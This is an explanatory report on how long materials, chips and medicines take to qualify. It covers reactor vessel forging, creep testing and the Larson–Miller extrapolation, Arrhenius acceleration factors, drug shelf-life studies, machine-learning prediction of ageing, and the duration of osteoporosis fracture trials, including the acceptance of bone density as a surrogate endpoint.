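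Equipment has been another obstacle. A vacuum chamber for a full-size vessel would have to be about 35 feet long, and the US Department of Energy's *Establishing Modular In-Chamber Electron Beam Welding Capability in the USA* notes that the country has no chamber close to that size. EPRI has proposed a modular chamber at about a third of the cost. Sheffield Forgemasters avoided the problem by creating a vacuum only around the joint, according to Stainless Steel World's *Fusion welding drastically reduces production time*.

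With faster welding, a manufacturer could assemble a vessel from a larger number of smaller forgings, which more forges can make. This would relieve the shortage of presses, but hydrogen would take just as long to leave the steel, because that depends on the thickness of the wall, not the size of the ring. Reactor companies also prefer fewer welds because operators have to inspect them throughout the life of the plant. Nuclear AMRC, a British research centre that has welded sections of a vessel at two-thirds scale, hopes its electron-beam welds will be similar enough to the surrounding steel to make these inspections unnecessary.

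Powder metallurgy could replace the forging. A manufacturer fills a shaped metal container with steel powder, then heats it and squeezes it with gas from all sides until the grains fuse. By the formula above, a grain 0.1 mm across would lose its hydrogen in a few seconds, so the hydrogen can escape before the grains are fused into a thick wall.

Since 2017, the United States has supported a project that aims to make a small reactor's vessel in less than 12 months and cut its cost by 40% (Gandy and Albert, 2023, *Establishing Modular In-Chamber Electron Beam Welding Capability in the USA*). EPRI Journal (2021) reported that manufacturers might be able to use powder metallurgy and electron-beam welding by about 2028.

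By February 2025 the researchers had made large vessel parts at two-thirds scale with excellent strength. *PM-HIP Development and Production of Large Nuclear Components* (Gandy, Albert and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had not achieved acceptable toughness, the ability to resist cracking, and attributes this partly to the quality of the powder. Size is also a problem, because EPRI gives the width of the largest suitable press as 72 inches (1.8 metres) and Sheffield's small vessel is 3 metres across. Larger parts would need a new press or have to be welded together from pieces.

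Kim, Cho and Chi (2026), in *Development and commercialization of innovative manufacturing technologies for SMR applications*, expect combining powder metallurgy, electron-beam welding and laser cladding to save about 18 months and 40% of the cost. Their estimate may not be independent, since the 40% matches the American project's target and most of the works they cite come from EPRI. In May 2026 they wrote that manufacturers still needed data on the steel and approval under the design codes, among other things, so the 2028 date looks optimistic.

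A country can also choose a reactor that needs no such vessel, but only at the start of a reactor programme. Whitton's *Start the Presses* recounts that Canada's engineers developed such a design because the country had no heavy forging press.

Companies that need forged vessels are trying to secure their places in the queue. Power Magazine reports that X-energy has reserved capacity at Doosan for the main steel components of 16 small reactors, and that Doosan has committed to building a separate factory for such work. In June 2026 the US government announced $17.5 billion for early orders of parts for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, according to Inbound Logistics' *DOE Injects $17.5 Billion Into Nuclear Supply Chain*. These orders are at-risk work, but all five projects plan to use the same reactor design, so if one fails, another may be able to use its parts.

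## Ageing tests for steels, chips and medicines

Reactor companies that want to use powder metallurgy instead of forging first need evidence that the new steel will last for decades. Makers of chips and medicines have the same problem on shorter timescales. Few of them can wait out a product's full lifetime before selling it, so they test samples under harsher conditions, usually at higher temperatures. They then calculate the acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of the test equals. An accelerated test can replace ten years with a few weeks, but only if the heat speeds up the damage that would occur in normal use and doesn't cause a different kind.

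### Creep tests

A hot steel pipe under pressure slowly stretches, even if the load is far too small to break it at once. This is called creep. To measure it, a laboratory hangs a weight on a steel rod inside a furnace and records the rod's length. The rod stretches quickly at first, then slowly and steadily for most of its life, then faster again as it begins to crack.

Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) started its longest creep test on 19 June 1969. NIMS (2011) announced that the test would reach 14,853 days on 27 February 2011, beating by nine hours the German record set by a Siemens test that ended in 2000. According to Guinness World Records' *Longest-running material creep test*, NIMS kept a rod 10 mm thick at 400 °C under a stress of 294 megapascals (MPa), a pull of about 2.4 tonnes. The only interruption lasted a year, while NIMS replaced its facilities.

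NIMS (2009) reported that three of its specimens had broken after more than 300,000 hours (34 years), and that 11 others were still under load after that time.

According to Science and Technology of Advanced Materials' *Measuring the wear and tear of metals* (2020), NIMS's predecessor began the programme in 1966 to find the stress that breaks each steel after 100,000 hours (11.4 years) at high temperature. Japan's power-plant rules followed the American design code, and engineers needed to know whether Japanese steel was as strong as the code assumed. Design codes still use this 100,000-hour strength to set the stress a designer may allow, according to NIMS's *Creep Data Unit*, which counted 152 published data sheets by April 2023. Some modern power plants have run for more than 200,000 hours, so an 11-year test covers only part of a plant's life.

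Rods under heavy loads break within days, while those under light loads take years. Engineers therefore learn a steel's short-term strength early but have to wait for its long-term strength, which matters most to the owner of a power plant.

### Trading heat for time

Most engineers can't wait 11 years for a result, so they test at higher temperatures and convert the time. Creep depends on atoms moving past obstacles in the metal, and heat makes such movements exponentially more frequent. For a given stress, the logarithm of the time to rupture is therefore roughly a constant divided by the temperature, minus another constant. Larson and Miller, two engineers at General Electric, rearranged this relation in 1952 into a single number:

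P = T(C + log t)

- P is the Larson–Miller parameter, which depends only on the stress.
- T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).
- t is the time to rupture in hours, and log is the logarithm to base 10.
- C is a constant that engineers fit to the data. For many steels it is about 20.

For 100,000 hours at 600 °C, P = 873 × (20 + 5) = 21,825. At 650 °C, the same P gives C + log t = 21,825/923 = 23.65, so log t = 3.65 and t is about 4,400 hours. The table repeats the calculation at 700 °C, and again with C = 30, which fits some high-chromium steels better.

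| Temperature | Equivalent time, C = 20 | Equivalent time, C = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) | 100,000 hours |
| 650 °C | 4,400 hours (6 months) | 1,270 hours |
| 700 °C | 270 hours (11 days) | 25 hours |

The last column shows how much time can be saved, and how much that saving depends on C. Suppose a rod breaks after 4,400 hours at 650 °C. If C = 20, the steel would last 100,000 hours at 600 °C under the same stress, but if C = 30, it would last about 370,000 hours. Only tests at several temperatures can show which constant is right, and the slow tests are the most informative.

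The formula itself may also be the wrong one. Two common alternatives, the Orr–Sherby–Dorn and Manson–Haferd formulas, relate time to temperature slightly differently. *低合金鋼の10万時間クリープ破断強度評価*, by Kazuhiro Kimura of NIMS and a co-author, analyses three low-alloy steels and finds that the Manson–Haferd formula suits one and the Larson–Miller formula another, although the two steels have similar compositions.

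Because of these uncertainties, engineers commonly extrapolate to no more than about three times the length of their longest tests. Under that rule, estimating a 100,000-hour strength requires tests of about 33,000 hours, or almost four years. Tests at higher temperatures help fill in the curve, but the four-year tests are still needed.

### High-chromium steels that weakened late

From the 1980s, power companies adopted steels with 9% to 12% chromium, which let them run plants with hotter steam and burn less fuel. The best known are Grades 91, 92 and 122. All three proved weaker than early tests suggested, and the bodies that write the design codes cut the stresses they permit.

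In 1999, European specialists put the 100,000-hour strength of Grade 92 steel at 600 °C at 123 MPa. In 2005, after longer tests, they lowered it by 8%, to 113 MPa. Even a cut of this size greatly shortens the expected life at a given load, because the time to rupture falls steeply as stress rises. If it falls with the tenth power of the stress, which is plausible for such steels, a pipe loaded to 123 MPa would last about 43,000 hours instead of 100,000.

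Codes set the permitted stress well below the rupture strength, often at two thirds of the average, so an error of this size doesn't burst every pipe. But it uses up margin that plants also need for weak batches of steel and for welds, which creep faster than the metal around them. In June 2004 steam leaked from a pipe at a modern thermal power plant. NIMS reports that investigators found the steel's creep strength was lower than the estimate used to set the permitted stress, and the authorities then reduced the permitted stress.

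The cause is a change in the steel's microstructure. When new, these steels contain many tiny particles of vanadium and niobium compounds, which obstruct the movements by which metal stretches. Over tens of thousands of hours, larger particles called the Z phase can form and consume the small ones, and the steel then loses strength much faster than expected from its first years. The Z phase tends to form fastest at around 650 °C, so a test sped up by heating the steel to 700 °C can break a rod before this damage has time to develop.

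Kimura's remedy, region splitting analysis, divides the results into tests at high and low stress and fits a separate curve to each group, so that the many quick tests don't outweigh the few slow ones. The authorities used it for the revision after the 2004 leak. A committee of Japanese power companies, steelmakers and plant manufacturers used it again for Grade 91 in 2015. When the committee repeated the analysis with newer data, its estimates for pipes fell further.

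Knowing about the Z phase isn't enough to predict how a particular steel will age. *Creep rupture strength and ductility of Gr. 92 steel* compares batches of Grade 92 at 600 °C and finds that their strengths differ mainly after 10,000 hours. Chromium promotes the Z phase, so the researchers expected batches with more chromium to weaken more, but they did not find this within the range they tested. Batches that were initially harder and had finer grains lost more strength. A one-year test ends before 10,000 hours, so a buyer who relied on one and chose the hardest batch could have picked the one that aged worst.

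### Twelve years to qualify Alloy 617

High-temperature reactors need metals that resist creep at temperatures where ordinary reactor steel would be far too weak. In the United States, designers choose these metals from a short list in the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME added Alloy 617 in the spring of 2020, making it the sixth material cleared for high-temperature reactors and the first new one in 30 years, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *New Alloy Material Approved for Use in High-Temperature Nuclear Plants* (2020).

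Qualifying an existing commercial alloy of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum took 12 years, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *INL-led team completes 12-year quest to add alloy to ASME toolkit* (2020). Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial Alloy Qualified for New Use, Expanding Nuclear Operating* describes the work, which the laboratory did with the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, industry consultants and foreign partners. The US Department of Energy contributed $15 million (Foro Nuclear, *A new material for high-temperature nuclear reactors*), an average of only $1.25 million a year.

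A qualification of this kind starts with the existing data and a decision about the temperatures and lifetimes that reactor designers need. Researchers then obtain several batches of the metal, in case one is unusually good, and make specimens from plain metal and from welds. They pull some specimens until the metal breaks and leave others under load for years. They also subject specimens to repeated changes of stress or temperature, as World Nuclear News' *Alloy clear for use in high-temperature reactors* notes. Finally, they turn the results into tables of permitted stresses and design rules, which ASME's committees review and vote on.

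Tests that combine creep with repeated loading are especially slow. A reactor part heats up, stays hot for weeks and cools again, and the long hot periods cause much of the damage. In the laboratory, 5,000 cycles take about seven months if each includes a one-hour hot period, and 5.7 years if each includes a ten-hour one. Researchers therefore use short hot periods and extrapolate to longer ones, which again relies on an inference about how the damage occurs.

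The approval allows designers to use Alloy 617 for 100,000 hours at up to 950 °C, about 200 degrees hotter than the materials already on the list. By the rule of three, the longest creep tests needed to support that limit last almost four years. Some of the other eight years presumably went into preparing specimens, running tests one after another, analysis and committee work, which more money and better planning could have shortened. A well-funded project could very likely finish in six or seven years. But a reactor designed to run for 60 years accumulates about 500,000 hours, five times what the approval covers, so its owner will have to replace the hottest parts or wait for more data.

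### What 1,000 hours in an oven show about a chip

Chipmakers use the same exponential relation as Larson and Miller, in the form that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius gave it in 1889:

AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

- AF is the acceleration factor.
- Ea is the activation energy of the process that damages the chip, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. Engineers give it in electronvolts (eV).
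- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- Tuse and Ttest are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin.

The 1,000-hour life test in a chip's qualification usually runs at 125 °C. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, the term (1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)/k is about 6.2 per electronvolt, and how much the test speeds up ageing depends on the activation energy.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use at 55 °C that 1,000 hours stand for |
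|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6 | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2½ years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

All four rows describe the same six-week oven test. Engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV when they don't know the actual value, but a chip contains many materials that fail in different ways. Metal atoms drift along the wiring, insulating layers break down, and the transistors' switching voltage slowly shifts. Each process has its own activation energy. Repeated warming and cooling cracks solder joints, and constant heat barely speeds this up, so manufacturers test for it separately.

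The temperature in use matters just as much. A processor in a data centre may run at 85 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor drops from 78 to about 10, and 1,000 hours of testing represent little more than a year of use. Engineers can't compensate just by making the oven hotter, because plastics and solder begin to fail in ways they never would in use. They also raise the voltage, which greatly speeds up some kinds of damage but requires a second formula with its own constants.

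Testing more chips gives a better estimate of how often they fail at random, but doesn't show how long they take to wear out. A common standard requires 77 chips from each of three production batches to survive the test. At an acceleration factor of 78, those 231 chips accumulate the equivalent of 18 million hours of use. If none fails, statisticians can be 95% confident that random failures occur less than about once in six million hours, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips should lose fewer than about 150 a year. At a factor of 22, the limit is about 500 a year. But even at a factor of 78, no chip in the test has aged by more than the equivalent of nine years. If the wiring wears out in the tenth year, all 231 chips can pass the test and all the data centre's chips can still fail soon after the ninth year.

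To find the activation energy, engineers run chips at three or more temperatures until enough of them fail, then cut them open to check that they failed in the same way. They can do much of this on small test structures while the manufacturing process is still being developed, long before a product's design is final. The 1,000-hour test of the finished chip mainly confirms that nothing unexpected has gone wrong. If the chip fails this test, engineers may have to make expensive changes to the design, manufacture new chips and test them for another six weeks.

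Doctors make a similar inference when they accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a change in bone density, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. The sign is useful only if the treatment affects the sign and the outcome through the same mechanism.

### Selling a medicine while its shelf-life test runs

A tablet can lose strength in its package or form harmful impurities, so its maker has to run stability tests to show how long it keeps. Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for these tests through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH adopted a new stability guideline, Q1, at a meeting in Prague on 17–18 November 2026 (GMP-Verlag, *ICH*). It consolidates a series of guidelines dated between 1996 and 2004, according to the US drug regulator, FDA (2025). ICH released the draft, *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025),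 for comment in April 2025. The final version makes several changes to the draft and is now ready for regulators to implement (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026).

For two decades, companies have followed the older guidelines. A company stores at least three batches at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity and tests them at intervals. It keeps other samples at 40 °C and 75% humidity for six months. An application for approval of a new medicine normally needs 12 months of data from the samples kept at 25 °C. The *Pharmaceutical Stability Guide 2026* from Qalitex Laboratories, which sells such tests, also gives 12 months as standard and adds that the studies continue through the shelf life.

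If the samples barely change under either storage condition, the older rules let the company claim a shelf life of up to twice the period it has data for, with a maximum of 12 extra months. Twelve months of data can therefore support a shelf life of 24 months. The hot samples partly justify this extension. If the activation energy is 0.9 eV, six months at 40 °C are equivalent to about 32 months at 25 °C, ignoring humidity. If it is only 0.5 eV, they are equivalent to about 15 months, so the rules don't let a company rely on the hot samples alone.

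The company can sell the medicine before the 24 months are up because its test samples are always older than the packs in the shops. In this invented but realistic timetable, the regulator takes ten months to decide and the company makes its first commercial batch just before launch.

| Month of the study | Event | Age of test samples | Age of oldest pack on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Study starts | 0 months | – |
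| 12 | Company applies, claiming 24 months | 12 months | – |
| 22 | Approval and first sale | 22 months | 0 months |
| 24 | Samples reach the claimed shelf life | 24 months | 2 months |
| 46 | First packs expire | 46 months | 24 months |

If the samples fail at month 24, no patient has a pack more than two months old, and the company can shorten the shelf life. Selling early is at-risk work with a small and known loss. Power companies similarly run plants on extrapolated creep data and inspect the pipes. However, a pipe is harder to withdraw than a batch of tablets, and it can fail between inspections.

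Stability tests also rarely delay a new medicine, because they run alongside clinical trials that usually take longer. They are more likely to do so when a company changes a tablet's ingredients or packaging late in development, or when the trials are unusually quick.

Companies that want an answer within weeks use a more aggressive version of the hot store. They keep tablets at several temperatures between about 50 and 80 °C and at several humidities, usually without packaging, and fit an extended Arrhenius formula:

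ln r = ln A − Ea/(kT) + B × RH

Here r is the rate at which an impurity forms, RH is the relative humidity in per cent, and A, Ea (the activation energy) and B are constants for the particular tablet. Suppose a tablet reaches its impurity limit in 14 days at 60 °C and 75% humidity, and that B is 0.04. At 25 °C and 60% humidity, it would reach the limit in about 4.2 years if the activation energy were 1.0 eV, but in about 1.8 years if it were 0.8 eV. Because a fifth less activation energy more than halves the predicted time, the protocol needs several temperatures. The extrapolation fails if the tablet melts or changes its crystal form in the oven.

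The approach can work for more delicate products if the heating is mild. *Long-term stability predictions of therapeutic monoclonal antibodies in solution using Arrhenius-based kinetics* (Kuzman, Bunc and colleagues, 2021) used up to six months of data from antibodies stored at temperatures such as 5, 25 and 40 °C to predict how they would keep in a refrigerator. Its predictions matched measurements from up to 36 months more closely than the usual straight-line extrapolation did. This is good evidence for antibodies of the kinds tested, but the formula could still fail for a protein that clumps by a different route at 40 °C than in a refrigerator.

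The ICH's draft included guidance on stability modelling, according to GMP-Verlag. If regulators accept such models more widely, companies could apply with less than a year of data in some cases, and the long study would continue as a check.

### Can a model predict ageing beyond its data?

Machine learning can predict ageing without a formula chosen in advance. Batteries have been the most common subject, because a laboratory can wear out hundreds of them in a few months. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charge-discharge cycles. The best model predicted the total number of cycles with an average error of 9.1%, using data from the first 100 cycles, before most cells had lost any noticeable capacity.

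More recent work attempts the harder task of predicting the life of a new design. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells and applied it to 123 large flat cells of industrial quality. The error in predicted average life was 7.2%, and they estimate the method saves 98% of the time companies now spend evaluating designs. If that holds up, a company could discard weak designs within days or weeks and fully test only the best.

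Both results show that a model can predict a long test from a short one if it has learned from other cells that went through the long test, but not that it can predict ageing over periods longer than anyone has observed. At one cycle an hour, a laboratory completes 2,300 cycles in 96 days. An electric car fully charged twice a week would take 22 years to reach that number. During that time, the cell also ages while the car is parked, through slow chemical reactions that a three-month test hardly captures. A model trained on the laboratory data therefore has little information about these reactions, even if its error is low.

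Creep is a better subject for a strict test, because NIMS has half a century of results, but how strict the test is depends on how researchers divide the data. Many train the model on a random share of the results and report how well it predicts the rest. The training data then includes other long tests, often of the same steel at a slightly different stress, so the model only has to fill gaps between known points. An engineer with a new steel has only short tests to work from. To imitate that position, researchers have to train the model only on tests shorter than, say, 10,000 hours and compare its forecasts with tests of 100,000 hours.

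The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a steel's strength is 200 MPa at 100 hours, 175 at 1,000 and 150 at 10,000, a loss of 25 MPa with each tenfold increase in time. After 10,000 hours, a change in microstructure raises that loss to 45 MPa, so the strength at 100,000 hours is 105 MPa. A model trained on the shorter tests can predict any one of them almost perfectly from the others, but it forecasts 125 MPa at 100,000 hours. That is 19% too high, a larger error than the one that led Europe's specialists to revise Grade 92.

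Estimating the long-term strength of heat-resistant steels still seems difficult, even for experts with the best data. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (2026), from NIMS, treats the choice of time–temperature formula and the division of the data as important to the estimate. Researchers have to make both choices before fitting the curve, guided by knowledge of the microstructure. A more flexible model can fit the existing data more closely, but a closer fit doesn't show which steels are about to change.

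Thermodynamic calculations can warn engineers that a steel will eventually weaken by showing that the Z phase is more stable than the particles it replaces, although the timing is much harder to compute. Researchers can also take rods out of the furnace after a few thousand hours and look for the first Z-phase particles under an electron microscope. The Grade 92 batches differed in hardness and grain size from the start, so a model that included these measurements might have identified the riskier batches before their strengths diverged. Fitting that model would have required data from long tests of similar steels.

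Better prediction could therefore greatly shorten the search for a new alloy, since researchers could reject most candidates early and start long tests only on promising ones. It could also shorten the approval of a steel that closely resembles a well-known one. For a steel with a new strengthening mechanism, researchers have no old tests to learn from. The fastest safe approach is probably to start the long tests at once, use the steel first in parts that operators can inspect and replace, and raise the permitted lifetime as results come in.

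## Clinical trials of osteoporosis drugs and of COVID-19 treatments

Doctors cannot speed up a fracture trial the way engineers can age a steel rod faster by heating it. To find out whether a drug prevents broken bones, they have to give it to thousands of people and wait until enough of them have had a fracture. Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, therefore usually last three to five years. In 2020 a British trial took only 89 days to show that a cheap steroid prevents deaths from severe COVID-19. It was faster partly because those deaths came within weeks and in large numbers, while fractures are rare even among people at high risk. The researchers also finished in days the preparations that usually take a year or more.

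### Three phases and the gaps between them

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. In phase I, researchers give it to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and choose a dose. In phase II, they look for signs that it works in patients. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and regulators rely mainly on these results when deciding whether to approve the drug.

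Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 90,366 trials in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*. The middle column of the table gives their median duration for a single trial. The right-hand column gives the average length of the whole phase for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Phase | One trial, median | Whole phase, successful drugs |
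|---|---|---|
| I | 7.5 months | 2.3 years |
| II | 23.3 months | 3.6 years |
| III | 22.5 months | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | – | 1.3 years |

Three trials of median length, run one after another, would take about four and a half years. Successful drugs took nine years to reach review, because companies often run several trials in one phase and pause between phases. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes trials of drugs already on sale, and a few very long trials raise an average more than a median. Trial length also varies greatly with the disease. Phase III trials averaged 59 months for cancer drugs and 15 months for vaccines.

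The median time from first testing in humans to approval was ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives the 2024 median as 8.9 years. Some of the increase may come from a different mix of drugs. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials made up a larger share of the trials that completed recruitment.

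A single trial goes through set-up, recruitment, follow-up and analysis. During set-up, each hospital gets ethics approval, agrees a contract and trains its staff. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* covers nine large heart trials that began recruiting between 2004 and 2012. The median hospital took 255 days to set up, while the fastest tenth took about 106. Approvals took a median of 132 days and contracts 143, and the two partly overlapped. The fast hospitals completed the same steps, so more than half of the typical hospital's set-up time was probably avoidable.

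Recruitment is often the longest part of a trial that companies can influence. According to Applied Clinical Trials, it took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Some of this effort is wasted because hospitals find fewer suitable patients than they expected. *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* reports that 24% of industry trials at one French children's research centre closed without enrolling anyone there.

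Researchers then follow each patient for a set time or until enough outcomes have occurred, and afterwards check and analyse the records. Industry trials at the French centre closed an average of 11 months after the last participant's last visit there, but much of that time may have been spent waiting for patients at other hospitals.

Between trials, companies study the results, raise money and prepare the next trial. These gaps were 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, according to an IQVIA press release on Business Wire. The IQVIA Institute reports that they grew by three months in 2025. If it measured them the same way, they now last about 20 months, or a sixth of the ten years.

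### Waiting for events

Doctors learn nothing about preventing fractures from a trial in which no one breaks a bone. Companies therefore often plan event-driven trials, in which they set a target number of events instead of a number of patients and analyse the results when they reach it. *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* describes this design as widely used. The target comes from a formula named after the statistician David Schoenfeld. For two groups of equal size, it is:

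D = 4(zα/2 + zβ)² / (ln HR)²

- D is the number of events needed in both groups together.
- HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that the drug prevents a fifth of the events.
- zα/2 sets the protection against a false alarm. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% level, at which a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference.
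- zβ sets the protection against missing a real effect. It is 1.28 for 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the effect.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the numerator is 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 42.0 and the denominator is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 844 events. *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives 845 for the same case.

The formula works like a test for a biased coin. If the drug did nothing, about 422 of the 844 events would occur in each group. If it prevents a fifth of the events that the treated group would otherwise have, that group will have about 375. This shortfall of 47 is 3.2 times the standard deviation expected from chance, large enough that the trial would probably still detect the effect if bad luck made the shortfall somewhat smaller.

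The number of patients determines how quickly the events occur, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose 2% of untreated patients and 1.6% of treated patients have an event each year, so the average across both groups is 1.8%.

| Patients | Events per year | Years to 844 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 | 4.7 |
| 20,000 | 360 | 2.3 |
| 40,000 | 720 | 1.2 |

These times start when everyone has joined and assume that no one drops out. In practice, recruitment limits what a company gains from a larger trial. If a company can recruit 1,000 patients a month and stops at 10,000, it reaches 844 events 5.1 years after the first patient joins. If it keeps recruiting, it reaches them in 2.8 years, with about 33,500 patients. Aiming for 40,000 wouldn't shorten the trial, which would end before the company had recruited that many. To finish within a year of the first patient joining, the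 company would have to recruit about 7,800 people a month, or 94,000 in total.

Researchers can also choose patients who are more likely to have an event. If the yearly risk is 4% instead of 2%, 10,000 patients produce the 844 events in 2.3 years. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* works through a heart failure trial that needs 1,548 deaths or hospital admissions. About 54% of patients would have one during the trial, so fewer than 2,900 are enough. For some infections, researchers can deliberately expose volunteers to the germ in what Cho and colleagues call human challenge trials, but deliberately causing hip fractures would be unethical.

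### What a larger trial cannot shorten

Larger trials are better at finding rare harms. If a drug injures one user in 5,000 within a month, about one case is expected among 5,000 treated patients and about four among 20,000. But if the injury appears only after three years of use, a trial that ends after 14 months will miss it, whatever its size. Similarly, chip engineers who test 231 chips for the equivalent of nine years can't detect failures that begin in the tenth.

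A one-year trial also cannot show whether a drug's benefit lasts longer than a year. If a drug protected bones for a year and then stopped working, the trial would make it look better than it is.

A smaller, slower trial can be more likely to detect a benefit that takes time to appear. Suppose a bone drug has no effect in the first year and then prevents a fifth of fractures. In the trial with 40,000 patients, about 800 of the 844 fractures would occur in the first year, so the trial would almost certainly miss the benefit. In the trial with 10,000 patients, only about 200 fractures would occur in that year, and the trial would still have a roughly 70% chance of detecting the benefit.

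Statisticians can use tests that are more sensitive to effects that change over time, although no test can detect a benefit before it begins. The more sensitive tests also need more events. The joint test in *An approach to trial design and analysis* requires about 20% more, or 1,018 instead of 845 in the example above.

### Fracture trials

Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to Ruxandra Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials. The US drug regulator puts the duration at two to five years.

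Osteoporosis trials are slow even though the drugs usually work. When researchers remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as women do after menopause, and its response to a drug is a good guide to the response in people. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Some of that difference may arise because many of the successful drugs closely resembled earlier ones. Despite the high success rate, Teslo counts only two osteoporosis candidates in late-stage development.

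The event formula helps explain the length of osteoporosis trials. Hip fractures are among the most serious fractures but also among the rarer ones. Suppose 0.5% of untreated patients break a hip each year and a drug prevents 40% of these fractures. The trial would need about 161 hip fractures, which would take four years to occur among 10,000 patients.

Good existing drugs make the problem worse. In 2008 Mary Bouxsein, a professor at Harvard Medical School, warned that partly effective treatments were setting a higher standard for new ones. Suppose 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year, an existing drug prevents 40% of fractures and a new one prevents 50%. The table shows how long a trial with 10,000 patients would take.

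| New drug compared with | Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.50 | 88 | 7 months |
| Existing drug | 0.83 | 1,264 | 11.5 years |

The new drug is the same in both rows. The second trial takes 20 times as long because the difference between the groups is much smaller and fewer patients have fractures. Companies can avoid the longer trial by using a placebo, but doctors may be unwilling to withhold an effective treatment from people at high risk.

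### Bone density in place of fractures

Doctors can measure bone density with an X-ray scan, so they can see within months or a few years whether a drug is strengthening bone. If density reliably predicts fractures, regulators can accept it as a surrogate endpoint in place of fractures.

Drug companies used bone density in this way until a major trial of fluoride discredited it. The drug increased bone density but did not reduce fractures. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from the American think tank IFP, explains that fluoride makes bone denser but more brittle because it alters the mineral itself. Most other osteoporosis drugs instead slow the breakdown of bone or help the body build more of it, but from the mid-1990s companies had to run large fracture trials for those drugs too.

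In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics started a project called SABRE to find out whether density was a good guide for other drugs. They needed no new patients, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured density as well as fractures. But the data belonged to many different companies, and some had changed owners through mergers. It took the team until 2018 to collect and analyse records of more than 150,000 people from about 50 trials. (University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* gives the number as 52.)

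The team compared how much each drug raised bone density with how many fractures it prevented. For spinal fractures, density explained more than 65% of the variation between trials, a level researchers often treat as indicating a strong surrogate. It explained about as much of the variation for non-spinal fractures as a group. The link was weaker for hip fractures alone, partly because there were fewer. The team estimated that a drug has to increase hip density by 3.18% to predict a significant reduction in hip fractures.

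SABRE first applied to the US regulator in 2018. The regulator promised a decision by January 2025 but did not accept bone density until 19 December 2025, 12 years after the project began. The project spent none of that time waiting for patients to have fractures. The team had about $2 million in total, and Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told IFP that more staff would have sped up data collection.

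FDA (2025) accepted the change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a measure in phase III trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. IFP estimates that a density trial would need 500 to 1,000 patients and take less than 18 months. That duration is too optimistic for a trial that uses the accepted measure, since each patient needs two years of follow-up. The regulator gives a range of two to five years for fracture trials, so the new measure shortens follow-up by up to three years, but saves no time compared with the shortest fracture trials.

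Recruitment could shrink by more than follow-up. In this example, a company recruits 500 patients a month for either kind of trial.

| | Fracture trial | Density trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Recruitment | 20 months | 2 months |
| Follow-up after the last patient joins | 36 months | 24 months |
| Total | 56 months | 26 months |

Recruitment accounts for 18 of the 30 months saved. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a company would use fewer hospitals for a smaller trial.

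A smaller trial is also worse at finding harms. Merck tested odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug, in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of stroke from 1% to 1.3%. A three-year trial of 16,000 women, half of them on the drug, would have on average 312 strokes with the drug and 240 without, which is a clear warning. A two-year trial of 1,000 women, split the same way, would have on average 13 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regulator that accepts bone density as evidence of effectiveness therefore has to get more of its safety evidence from elsewhere, such as monitoring after approval.

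Shorter trials can also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that about 92% of approvals in blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The two groups of diseases differ in other ways, but the study's explanation that shorter trials attract investment is plausible, because a drug that reaches the market earlier has more years of patent protection left.

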